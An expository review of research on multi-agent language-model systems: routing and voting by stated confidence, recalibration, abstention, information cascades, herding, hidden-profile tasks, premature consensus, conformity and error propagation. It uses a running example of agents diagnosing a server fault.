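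### An audit of routing by confidence

Some systems also use confidence to choose which agent speaks. Jiang and colleagues, at Argonne National Laboratory, examined each step of such a system. In each round of the maths discussions, three copies of gpt-oss-120b each enter an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100 on a private form (the poll). A program called a router then picks the most confident agent, breaking ties by list order. That agent writes its public message without seeing the others' forms, and only this message enters the discussion.

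In one case, the right answer was 27. The three agents entered 27, 24 and 30, all with a confidence of 78. The router picked the first agent, which had the right answer, but its public message gave 24. The group recovered in the next round.

The agents' AUROC of 0.72 on the maths problems suggests that the most confident agent would be a good choice of speaker. To check this, Jiang and colleagues took 9,653 recorded polls and calculated how often different rules would have picked a right answer:

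| Rule | Right answer picked |
|---|---|
| Random choice among readable answers | 49.0% |
| Random choice among the agents tied for most confident | 49.3% |
| Majority vote | 49.6% |
| Most confident agent, first on the list if tied | 49.7% |
| Model trained to predict which answers are right | 49.9% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 50.1% |
| Perfect choice | 54.9% |

The five fixed rules were within 1.1 points of each other, and the trained model fell in the same range. Even a perfect choice would have gained only about five points, because the agents were copies of one model, run without random variation, and were usually all correct or all wrong. Only 1,184 of 11,122 polls contained both a correct and a wrong answer.

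The AUROC of 0.72 also overstates how useful stated confidence is to the router, because it compares answers across different problems. The router has to choose between three answers to the same problem. An agent that states 90% on easy problems and 60% on hard ones will get a high AUROC even if its confidence doesn't help with that choice. In the polls with both right and wrong answers, the right answer had the higher confidence only 57% of the time, counting a tie as half. The trained model had the same weakness. Its AUROC was 0.81, but it relied most on the number of rounds so far, which is the same for every agent in a poll.

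With other models and questions, confidence could be worse than useless. Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with Google's Gemma 4 31B and with multiple-choice questions in biology:

| Agents and subject | Stated confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Most confident agent right | Random choice right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, maths | 79.0% | 51.8% | 0.72 | 49.7% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss, biology | 72.9% | 59.3% | 0.64 | 53.2% | 56.9% |
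| Gemma, biology | 87.9% | 49.1% | 0.54 | 39.9% | 45.5% |
| Gemma, maths | 83.9% | 49.1% | 0.44 | 36.2% | 47.4% |

In three of the four combinations, the most confident agent was a worse choice than a random one. With Gemma, it was worse by 5.6 points in biology and 11.2 in maths. The audit gives no margins of error for the individual combinations, so the smaller gap for gpt-oss in biology is uncertain. The exception was gpt-oss on maths, and a developer who had tested the router only on that combination would have concluded that it was harmless.

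The maths groups solved more problems in the end than a single agent revising its own work (89.2% compared with 78.8%), but used 12.8 times as many tokens. Choosing the speaker at random would have worked about as well, so little of the groups' advantage in accuracy can have come from the confidence scores.

The router's good choice can also be undone when the agent speaks, because the agent may give a different answer from the one on its form. This happened in about a fifth of the public messages in the gpt-oss maths discussions. Of these changes, 25.7% replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 17.4% did the opposite. Most of the new answers (62.4%) matched nothing the speaker could see, so imitation of other agents explains only a minority of the changes. Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents change their answers because the form has room only for a bare answer, while the message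 lets them work through the problem again, but they did not test this. In the other three combinations, the changes raised accuracy on balance.

Whether accuracy rises or falls when an agent changes its answer, the confidence on the form still refers to the old answer. In the example with three answers, the speaker gave its 78% confidence for 27, so that figure shouldn't be applied to its public answer of 24.

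### Why recalibration did not improve the choice

Overconfidence itself was easy to remove. Jiang and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each level of stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that level, adjusted where necessary so that a higher level never gets a lower value. If answers stated at 80% are right half the time and answers stated at 90% are right 60% of the time, 80% becomes 50% and 90% becomes 60%. The method reduced the ECE in the maths discussions from 0.278 to 0.008.

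However, the 90% answer still ranks above the 80% answer. The procedure can create ties but can't reverse an order, so the AUROC did not improve. It also applies the same correction to all three agents, so the agent that was most confident before still has the highest stated confidence, or ties for it.

Recalibration does help in deciding whether an answer is good enough to use. Before recalibration, a 70% confidence threshold would have kept 75% of the answers, of which 59% were right. Afterwards, the same threshold kept 14%, of which 91% were right.

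Gemma's maths answers are an extreme case. Recalibration reduced their ECE from 0.443 to 0.001, which is almost perfect. But their original AUROC was 0.44, meaning that wrong answers tended to get slightly higher confidence than correct ones. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of scores, so it moved almost all of them to about 49%, the agents' overall accuracy, making them useless for choosing between answers.

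Correcting each agent's stated confidence separately can change which agent ranks higher. If one model is right 60% of the time when it states 90% confidence, and another is right 70% of the time when it states 70%, correction moves the second model ahead of the first.

### A vote that an overconfident minority wins

Confidence-weighted voting adds up the confidence behind each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If agent $i$ gives answer $y_i$ with confidence $c_i$, the score of answer $y$ is

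$$s(y) = \sum_{i\,:\,y_i = y} c_i$$

Suppose the shop adds a network agent and an application agent, which reads the logs of the shop's own software. Two of the five agents now blame a memory leak, and three correctly blame the full disk.

| Agent | Diagnosis | Stated confidence | Confidence corrected by record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | memory leak | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Application | memory leak | 0.90 | 0.60 |
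| Metrics | full disk | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Change | full disk | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Network | full disk | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| **Total for memory leak** | | **1.75** | **1.25** |
| **Total for full disk** | | **1.70** | **1.70** |

With the stated confidences, the two overconfident agents win 1.75 to 1.70 and the system restarts the server, although a simple majority vote would have made the right choice.

The last column uses the correction from Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*. This method divides the confidence scale into three equal bands. For each agent and band, it keeps running averages of the agent's accuracy, $\hat{a}$, and its stated confidence, $\bar{c}$. After each outcome $o$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong), it updates them with a small learning rate $\alpha$:

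$$\hat{a} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\hat{a} + \alpha\,o, \qquad \bar{c} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\bar{c} + \alpha\,c$$

It then multiplies the agent's next confidence in that band by $\hat{a}/\bar{c}$. In the example, the application agent has been right 60% of the time in the top band, at an average stated confidence of 90%, so its 0.90 becomes 0.60. The log agent has been right 70% of the time at an average of 91%, so its 0.85 becomes 0.65. The other three agents are calibrated, so their numbers stay the same. The full disk now wins by 1.70 to 1.25.

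The correction still gives the log agent too much credit when it states 85% confidence. Those diagnoses are right only one time in four, but they fall into the same band as its 95% diagnoses, so the correction averages its worst diagnoses with its best. Narrower bands would separate the two but would need more past cases, and data is already limited with three bands. At the learning rate Armstrong used, 0.04, the first ten outcomes in a band supply only about a third of the estimate, and the rest comes from the starting assumption that the agent is calibrated.

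Armstrong proves that counting failures more heavily than successes makes the accuracy estimate wrong in the long run. If failures count double, the estimate for an agent that is right 80% of the time settles at about 67%.

The method was tested on a pool of 18 models. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, models with higher average confidence tended to be less accurate. When one model wrote a correct program and another wrote an incorrect one for the same task, the more confident model was usually wrong. Using corrected rather than raw confidence raised the rate at which the vote picked a correct program by 4.3 percentage points on one of three coding benchmarks and 14.0 points on another, with no such gain on the third.

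However, these votes differ from the one in the shop in two ways. Two programs counted as the same answer only if their text was essentially identical, so many answers probably had only one supporter, and the vote then picked the model with the highest corrected confidence. In the main experiments, the system also learned whether each model's answer was right, even if it had not selected that answer. Automatic tests provide this information for code, but the shop may never find out whether a rejected diagnosis was correct.

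Adding up confidences also limits how much a real expert can contribute. An agent that is right 99% of the time scores at most 0.99, so it loses to two agents at 55%, which total 1.10. If the three have independent evidence and only two answers are possible, the odds are actually about 66 to 1 in the expert's favour. The best rule under those conditions weights each vote by its log-odds:

$$w_i = \ln\frac{c_i}{1-c_i}$$

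The expert then has a weight of 4.60, and its two opponents have a combined weight of 0.40. But the same rule also gives more power to an agent that only claims to be an expert. With the stated confidences in the table, the memory leak would win by 3.93 to 0.81 instead of by a narrow margin.

Log-odds weighting also counts shared evidence twice. Elahi and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the combined log-odds by a discount fitted to each pair of models. In 118 of 120 settings, the discount was below 1, and its median across all settings was 0.65. If two agents each give the same answer 80% confidence, a discount of 0.65 lowers their combined confidence from 94% to 86%. For stated confidence, the discount reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of one of their methods from 0.112 to 0.063 without changing the answers it chose.

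A weighted vote that included both agents' answers from before and after the debate scored between 0.9 points below and 3.8 points above the better model alone. Debate alone scored as much as 8.2 points below that model. Keeping the first answers in the vote preserves evidence from before the agents influenced each other.

### Ignoring what agents say about themselves

A group can also combine its agents' answers without using stated confidence. Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, record only which agent proposed, challenged or conceded which answer. They estimate each agent's reliability from questions with known answers, and about 25 were enough. In the simplest case, with two possible answers and one vote per agent, each vote's weight is again the log-odds, but calculated from the agent's estimated reliability instead of its stated confidence.

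An agent cannot gain influence here by sounding sure. When Stan and Napoletano shuffled the stated confidences across 4,500 recorded discussions, none of the results changed. Their main group had three fairly small models with reliabilities of about 74%, 68% and 68%, which would give them weights of 1.05, 0.75 and 0.75, so the best agent could not outvote the other two together. An agent that is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, so its support for an answer counts against that answer.

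On sets of claims to verify, the method had an expected calibration error of 0.016 and was 1.7 points more accurate than a simple vote. A recalibrated alternative that used the same labelled questions was equally well calibrated and more accurate. The advantage therefore seems to come more from having a track record than from this particular way of using it.

The drawback is that an agent gets the same weight whether it is sure or guessing. The log agent's reliable diagnoses at 0.95 would count no more than its mostly wrong ones at 0.85. Ignoring stated confidence wastes useful information from an agent like this, though for Gemma on maths it would remove a misleading signal. A track record can also go out of date, because an agent that was reliable on the test questions but later becomes unreliable keeps its high weight until someone estimates it again.

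### Letting unsure agents abstain

Abstention makes less use of confidence, because each agent votes only if it is sure enough and doesn't report a number. The usual mathematical argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem. If the voters' errors are independent and each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

The argument also holds when some agents abstain. Suppose each agent votes for the right answer with probability $a$, votes for a wrong one with probability $b$, and otherwise abstains. If a right vote counts as +1, a wrong vote as −1 and an abstention as 0, the average in a large group with independent votes is close to $a - b$. The right answer therefore almost certainly wins whenever $a > b$, even if most agents abstain.

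In a small group, abstention can help or hurt. Suppose nine agents choose between two answers. On each question, each agent has a one-in-three chance of being sure, and when it is sure, it is right 90% of the time. A coin flip settles ties. The table shows how often the group is right.

| Accuracy of unsure agents | Everyone votes | Unsure agents abstain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 94% |
| 60% | 90% | 94% |
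| 70% | 96% | 94% |

An agent's vote helps this group only if the agent is right more than about 65% of the time, not just more than 50%. An agent that is right 60% of the time would help if it voted alone, but here its vote dilutes those of more accurate agents. With accurate log-odds weights, no agent would need to abstain, because an unsure agent's vote would count for little.

All of this depends on discrimination, meaning that agents are right more often when they are sure. Suppose the agents have the same average accuracy as in the first row of the table, 63%, but are right equally often whether they are sure or not. The group is still right 80% of the time if everyone votes. If the "unsure" agents abstain, that falls to 67%, because the group loses two thirds of its votes and the remaining votes are no more accurate. The agents must also actually abstain, which the models in Aggarwal's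 share-price experiment often would not do.

Abstention can't correct errors that the confident agents share. When all three agents in Stan and Napoletano's groups agreed, they were wrong 18% of the time. If agents with the same reliabilities made independent errors, unanimous answers would be wrong only about 7% of the time. In the shop, the log agent and the application agent may both be sure of a memory leak because both read messages about the same memory shortage. Neither would abstain, so the group would count the same evidence twice.

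## How does an early answer steer the rest of the group?

The log agent and the application agent agreed that there was a memory leak because they had read messages about the same shortage. Agents with separate evidence can also make the same mistake if they answer in turn and see the earlier answers. Each may reasonably follow those answers instead of its own evidence, and the group's answer then depends on the first answers given. Economists have calculated how often this process leads perfectly rational agents to a wrong answer. Experiments show that language models give early answers extra weight, but they also change many of their answers for reasons that have little to do with other agents.

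### Information cascades

Suppose a line of agents must choose between "memory leak" and "full disk", which are equally likely at the start. Each agent has one private piece of evidence, called a signal, that points to the true cause two thirds of the time, independently of the other signals. Each agent sees which causes the earlier agents named, but not their evidence. Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch introduced this kind of model in 1992. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with an explicit tie rule, under which an agent that finds both options equally likely follows its own signal.

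The first agent names the cause its signal points to. The second agent's choice reveals its signal too. If its signal agrees with the first agent's, it names the same cause. If the signals disagree, they cancel out, and the tie rule makes the second agent name the other cause.

If the first two agents agree, the third will join them even if its own signal points the other way, because two signals outweigh one and the odds are still 2 to 1 in favour of their answer. Its choice then reveals nothing about its signal, so the fourth agent is in the same position as the third, and so is every agent after it. This is called an information cascade. If the first two agents disagree, the third is in the same position as the first.

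The first two agents are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Because a disagreement only restarts the process, the chance that the group locks onto the wrong answer is

$$\frac{1/9}{4/9 + 1/9} = \frac{1}{5}$$

By the sixth agent, 91% of groups have already locked in. The table compares the last agent in such a line with a majority vote among agents that don't see each other's answers.

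| Number of agents | Last agent in the line is wrong | Majority vote is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 11 | 20.2% | 12.2% |
| 101 | 20.0% | 0.03% |

A line of 101 agents is therefore only slightly more reliable than five independent votes. An observer who sees 100 agents agree on a memory leak may think there is a lot of evidence for it, but the agreement could rest on only two signals.

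If undecided agents break ties by flipping a coin instead, the share of groups that lock onto the wrong answer rises from 20% to 2/7, or about 29%. The second agent may then agree with the first because of the coin, so their agreement is weaker evidence, but it is still enough to start a cascade.

In theory, a cascade is also easy to break. Two agreeing signals justify only 80% confidence, however many agents have joined since. An agent whose own evidence is right more than 80% of the time should follow that evidence. If the metrics agent's graph is right 95% of the time and shows a full disk, the probability of a memory leak drops from 80% to 17%. The agents would also avoid the cascade if they shared their evidence as well as their conclusions, or if they all answered before seeing each other's answers.

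### Herding in parallel worlds

Real language models may give earlier choices more or less weight than this theory implies. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested models with a design based on Music Lab, an experiment published in 2006 in which people could download unknown songs in several separate "worlds". If a song becomes a hit in one world and fails in another, it is probably because the early listeners differed by chance.

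The agents in the new study each saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read the lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran 17 worlds:

| Worlds per model | Agents in each | What the agents saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order |
| 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with the number of recommendations so far |
| 8 | 720 | Titles sorted by the number of recommendations so far |

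Let $p_0(i)$ be song $i$'s share of all recommendations when agents choose independently, and $p(i)$ its share in a world where they see the counts. The researchers measured how far apart the two are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if they are identical:

$$D = \sum_{i} p(i)\,\log\frac{p(i)}{p_0(i)}$$

Seeing the counts moved every model away from its independent choices. The average divergence was about nine times that of people in Music Lab when agents saw only the counts, and four times when the list was also sorted by popularity.

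The outcome also depended heavily on the earliest choices. In the worlds with a sorted list, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the remaining choices better than the songs' independent popularity did for all 13 models. With counts but no sorting, this was true of 12 models. Among people, it was true only when the list was sorted.

People's later choices also tended to correct the early ones. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, the second half of the downloads matched the songs' independent popularity better than the first half. The models' choices did not consistently shift in either direction, and the average change in the sorted worlds was close to zero. A longer run with the models might still have produced a correction.

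The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to songs by real bands and sampled as many as they liked, while the agents read lyrics and always sampled four. Letting agents choose twelve songs instead of four reduced the herding but didn't eliminate it. The models can be compared more directly with each other, because they all did the same task. More capable models herded less, with a correlation of −0.85 between a general capability index and divergence in the sorted worlds. GPT-5 came close to the human level in those worlds, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far.

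No song is the right answer, so this experiment measures herding, not error. Following the counts can even be sensible if they reflect quality. But the counts also affected which songs the agents considered. Agents could already see the counts when they picked songs from the 48 titles, and they could recommend only songs they had picked. A similar effect would be worrying in a group that is looking for a fault, because the group may never investigate a cause that no early agent mentions.

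### The first speaker and the first partner

Speaking order matters even with only two agents. In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) had pairs of agents argue for and against controversial propositions, each trying to convince the other. The agent that opened the debate won 58% to 69% of the time, depending on the model and the side. The table shows the effect on the side arguing in favour. The last column assumes that every debate had a winner.

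| Model | Side in favour wins when it starts | Side in favour wins when it speaks second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69% | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66% | 34% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 58% | 38% |

Swapping the order of the speakers changes a side's chance of winning a debate by 20 to 36 percentage points, even though it argues the same position. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest this may be because training on human approval inclines models to agree with what they read. Most of the debates included an agent instructed to be uncivil, which also helped it win, but the first speaker's advantage did not depend on that. The debates were about matters of opinion, so a side won when its opponent gave in, whether or not it was right.

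Early experience can also determine which peer an agent consults. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent pass an arithmetic question to one of two peers in each of 50 rounds. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. The agent saw each peer's record so far, but not these rates.

A few rounds are not enough to tell such similar peers apart. After one question each, the worse peer is ahead 20% of the time and the two are level 50% of the time. A good strategy therefore keeps testing the peer it knows less about. One standard method, the upper confidence bound, picks the peer $j$ with the highest value of

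$$\hat{p}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_j}}$$

Here $\hat{p}_j$ is the peer's success rate so far, $n_j$ is how often the agent has asked it, and $t$ is the number of rounds played. The second term is a bonus that shrinks each time the agent asks that peer.

Choi and colleagues ran the task 30 times with this method and with each of three language models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. The method mostly chose the better peer but kept trying the other. The language models tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it almost to the end, and in many runs that was the worse peer.

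The agents' clearer failure was that they stopped testing their peers when they still had almost no evidence. Choosing the worse peer is not a serious failure in itself, because even an agent that asked each peer 25 times would see the worse one ahead in about a fifth of runs and the two tied in nearly a tenth. Using the worse peer for all 50 rounds also loses only five right answers on average. Stopping that early would lose more if the gap between the peers were larger.

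Asking agents to explore more did not reliably help. In a further set of tasks with several different agents, telling them to balance trying new peers with using proven ones often worked worse than choosing peers at random. Choi and colleagues got better results from a program that chose peers for the agents, using a bonus similar to the one above.

### Facts that only one agent holds

In the cascade model, agents can't see each other's evidence. Language model agents can talk, so they could avoid this problem by telling each other what they know. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) tests whether they do, using HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks based on a social psychology design called the hidden profile. In each task, the facts that all agents share favour a wrong option. Each agent also has facts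 that the others lack, and the group can identify the right option only by combining them. The agents don't know that their information differs.

In one task, four agents must decide where to evacuate people. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge, and that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel. North Hill looks worst, with a mudslide on its walking trails and a school that offers little privacy. The remaining four facts are divided among the agents:

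| Agent | Fact that only this agent knows |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck |

The first two facts together rule out the bridge and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves North Hill. None of the four facts is enough on its own.

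Across 15 models from 2025, groups chose the right option 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The best group, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, while the same model alone with all the facts reached 98.1%. Models that did better alone did not consistently do better in a group.

People also struggle with these tasks. On three of them, human participants were right 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it, and those who had all the facts from the start were right 60.4% of the time. GPT-4.1 was right 0.8% of the time before discussion, 23.3% after it, and 73.3% when it had all the facts.

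To find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them, Li and colleagues changed how the groups communicated. They tested each change on the same 18 tasks:

| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gives one or two facts and an objection to the leading option, then the group decides | 80.0% | 72.7% |
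| Each agent's first message contains all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents nearly always found the right answer when every fact was in the conversation, so the main problem was that they failed to mention some facts. Weaker groups tended to agree on an option that the shared facts supported before anyone mentioned the unshared ones. In the shop, the metrics agent might discuss memory use at length because the log agent raised it, and never mention that the disk is full.

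The size of the improvement may be specific to these 18 tasks, because ordinary discussion did unusually badly on them. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.3% on these tasks but 55.0% on the whole benchmark. Telling the agents to share everything they knew worked less well than putting the facts in their messages. In a separate test on three tasks, that instruction raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to only 46.7%.

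More discussion and more agents did not make up for agents failing to share information. GPT-4.1 did no better with 20 rounds than with 15. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 points in groups of three, 20 points in groups of six and less than one point in groups of seven, although most group sizes had only five to seven tasks. Adding one agent instructed to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% on three tasks, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

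The 30.1% comes from tasks in which the shared facts always point to the wrong answer, and the researchers selected most of these tasks because GPT-4.1 agents usually failed them without the missing facts. It therefore doesn't estimate how often groups of agents fail in general. A group whose shared facts point to the right answer could agree just as early and be right.

### Premature consensus in failed debates

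Early agreement is common in ordinary debates that fail. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran groups of open-weight models on 7,300 task instances, including medical, financial, ethical and programming questions. Of these, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. Among the 3,211 failed runs that had more than one round of discussion, they found premature consensus in 1,913 (59.6%). The only more common specific failure was persistent wrong framing, where the group kept to a mistaken view of the problem after a correction (1,993 runs). A run could have both labels.

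Language models did most of the labelling. GPT-5.4-nano summarised each failed run, proposed descriptions of what went wrong and assigned them to categories, and GPT-4.1-mini helped sort the difficult cases. To check the labels, three people annotated each of 200 randomly chosen runs. The automatic labels matched the agreed human labels with an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 means that no labels are missing or superfluous.

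This check supports the view that the labels describe the runs accurately, but it doesn't show that early agreement caused the failures. The labelling model was told that the runs had failed and was looking for errors in them. When Pitre and colleagues labelled 500 successful debates without revealing the outcome, 20% had premature consensus, compared with 71% of failed debates on the same datasets. The labelling instructions differed between the two sets, which may explain some of that gap.

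Pitre and colleagues also made a stricter comparison. For each of 152 questions, they paired a debate that got it right with one that got it wrong. Another model labelled all 304 debates without knowing the outcomes. It found premature consensus in 134, split almost evenly between right and wrong debates. The labels were noisy, as two labelling runs agreed on only 81% of debates. Still, the result suggests that groups often agree without enough checking, both when their answer is right and when it is wrong. More discussion would therefore not necessarily have prevented the 1,913 failures in which groups settled too soon.

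Groups tended to keep their initial majority answer. Across six of the datasets, a correct initial majority ended up wrong in only 9% of cases, while an incorrect one ended up right in 34%. On balance, the discussions corrected more group answers than they made wrong. The exception was ethical judgements, where 12.3% of all debates went from right to wrong and only 3.3% from wrong to right.

Giving the agents access to evidence reduced failures more than adding agents did. On two sets of questions that require combining several documents, letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures.

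### Answers that change with no peer present

An agent that changes its answer after a round of debate may be following other agents, or it may have changed simply because someone asked again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions independently. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent then answered again under three separate conditions, always starting from its original answer.

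| What the agent saw before answering again | Answers changed | Accuracy of individual agents |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own earlier answer | 37.0% | 42.2% |
| The other agents' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% |
| The other agents' answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% |

The first condition controls for reconsideration. More than a third of the answers changed without any peer, so counting every change in a debate as conformity would greatly overstate conformity. This baseline also varies between models, at 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus on the same benchmark.

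To isolate the influence of peers, Hao and colleagues looked only at the 3,277 cases in which the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 960 of them (29.3%), the agent switched to a peer's answer after seeing the others' choices. Switching helped slightly more often than it harmed, correcting an error in 349 cases and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 295. In the other 316, the agent went from one wrong answer to another.

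Whether copying peers helps an agent depends on the answers those peers give. About half of the agents that kept a wrong answer when alone had no peer with the right one, so copying could not have corrected them. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues chose the answers of four peers themselves. The agent was right 5.6% of the time when no peer gave the right answer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A single correct peer therefore has little influence when the other three agree on a wrong answer.

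The gains for individual agents did not carry over to the group. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 76.2% of the time at the start and 77.35% of the time after the agents had reconsidered alone. It was also right 77.35% of the time after they had read each other's full reasoning, which used 57% more tokens. The test covered one round of discussion among copies of one model, which have less new information to offer each other than agents with different tools or documents.

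In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested longer debates among smaller models, using teams of ten copies of a model with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared debate with two controls. In one, each agent revised its answer alone, which shows the effect of being asked to revise. In the other, each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems, which shows the effect of extra text in the prompt. Debate was never more accurate than revising alone, but used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

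A model that changes its answer to match a peer's may not be doing so because of the peer. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026), six models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered a question, read a few inserted lines and answered again. The table shows how often models abandoned an initially correct answer.

| Inserted text | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
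| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| An answer option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| Six lines with a wrong answer and no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same lines, each from a numbered person | 57.4% |
| The same lines, each from a member of an expert panel | 79.4% |

The request to double-check measures how unstable the answers are, and the neutral reminders measure the effect of added text. The non-existent option tests whether anything that looks like an answer would sway the model, and this option barely swayed it. A wrong answer repeated in lines without a speaker had most of the effect by itself. Adding numbered people reduced that effect, and adding experts raised it by 13 points.

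In the cascade model, an agent follows others because their choices reveal evidence. These language models, however, followed a sentence that was not attributed to anyone and gave no reason. Repeating a single sentence could be more persuasive than several named speakers giving the same answer, so a model may treat one agent's repeated claim as if a majority had made it.

However, some of the 66.5% is probably disruption caused by the inserted lines rather than persuasion, because models that already had the right answer still abandoned it in 25.7% of cases when the six lines asserted that same answer. In the main test, the wrong answer was always the model's own second choice, but a randomly chosen wrong answer had nearly the same effect (60.7%). Hu and Qu did not include larger models in these tests.

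### Confidence beyond every starting point

If agents only moved towards each other, a discussion could never make the group more confident in an answer than its most confident member was at the start. Suppose three agents assign probabilities of 30%, 40% and 50% to the full disk. However often they average their views, none can go above 50%. Standard models of group opinion have this limit, including those in which people also hold on to their first opinion.

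In an experiment reported in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026), three language model agents diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms. The agents were arranged in a ring, and in each of five rounds an agent saw its own last answer and that of one neighbour. In some runs, the probability assigned to the right disease rose above the highest value any agent had given at the start.

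They explain this with a hidden anchor, a belief that pulls on the agent throughout the discussion and may differ from its first answer. If $x_i$ is agent $i$'s current probability for a disease, $x_j$ its neighbour's and $b_i$ the anchor, then its next probability is

$$x_i' = x_i + \alpha\,(x_j - x_i) + \beta_i\,(b_i - x_i)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly the neighbour pulls the agent, and $\beta_i$ sets how strongly the anchor does. With both weights at 0.3, an agent at 50% with a neighbour at 40% and an anchor at 80% moves to 56%. Averaging alone would move it to 47%.

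A later probability that goes past the starting values is weak evidence for an anchor. Each run has three initial probabilities and fifteen later ones, so the highest would come after the start five times out of six even if the numbers only fluctuated at random. Confidence can also rise during a debate without good reason, as it did for both sides in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment.

Pokharel and Dantu therefore ran a harder test. They estimated the anchors from some runs of a case and used them to predict the changes in another run of the same case. For Llama-3.1-70B, the anchors explained 44% of the variation in those changes, compared with about 5% for the standard models. For Qwen3-32B, they did no better on average than the standard models (8% against 10%). For gpt-oss-20b, predictions with anchors were less accurate than assuming the average change every time. The evidence for anchors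 is therefore clear for one model out of three, and it comes from ten cases with three runs each.

An anchor, where one exists, gives a group some protection against an early mistake, because an agent can keep returning to the right answer while its neighbour repeats a wrong one. But the equation doesn't require the anchor to be correct. If the log agent's anchor is "memory leak", it will keep drifting back to that diagnosis even after the metrics agent has shown it the full disk.

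## How does a wrong commitment spread through the system?

When the log agent settles on "memory leak", other agents may build on its diagnosis. In a pipeline, the planning agent may send the repair agent just the instruction "restart the database server", which makes sense only if there is a memory leak but doesn't mention one.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an agent as adopting a false claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion would no longer hold without the claim. A search of the messages for "memory leak" would find the log agent's error but miss the two agents that acted on it.

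An agent can also introduce an error when it hands work to another agent. If the planning agent wrote "the metrics confirm the leak" without having received any metrics, its statement would be unsupported even if there were a leak. Xie and colleagues track unsupported claims the same way as factual errors, because later agents rely on both.

### When an error grows

Their model resembles those for the spread of a disease. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ holds the false claim in round $t$. The adoption rate $\beta$ is the chance that an agent takes over the claim after reading one other agent that holds it. The correction rate $\delta$ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it before the next round. Then

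$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta\,s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $j$ runs over the agents whose messages agent $i$ reads. The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and keeps it. The second covers an agent that did not hold it and takes it over from at least one of the others.

While all these probabilities are small, the chances of adopting the claim from different agents simply add up. Writing the probabilities as a vector $\mathbf{s}$ gives

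$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \bigl[(1-\delta)I + \beta A\bigr]\,\mathbf{s}(t)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $A$ has a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. The spectral radius $\rho(A)$ measures how strongly the connections multiply a small error from round to round. In the long run, the error changes by a factor of $1-\delta+\beta\rho(A)$ per round, so it grows at first if

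$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

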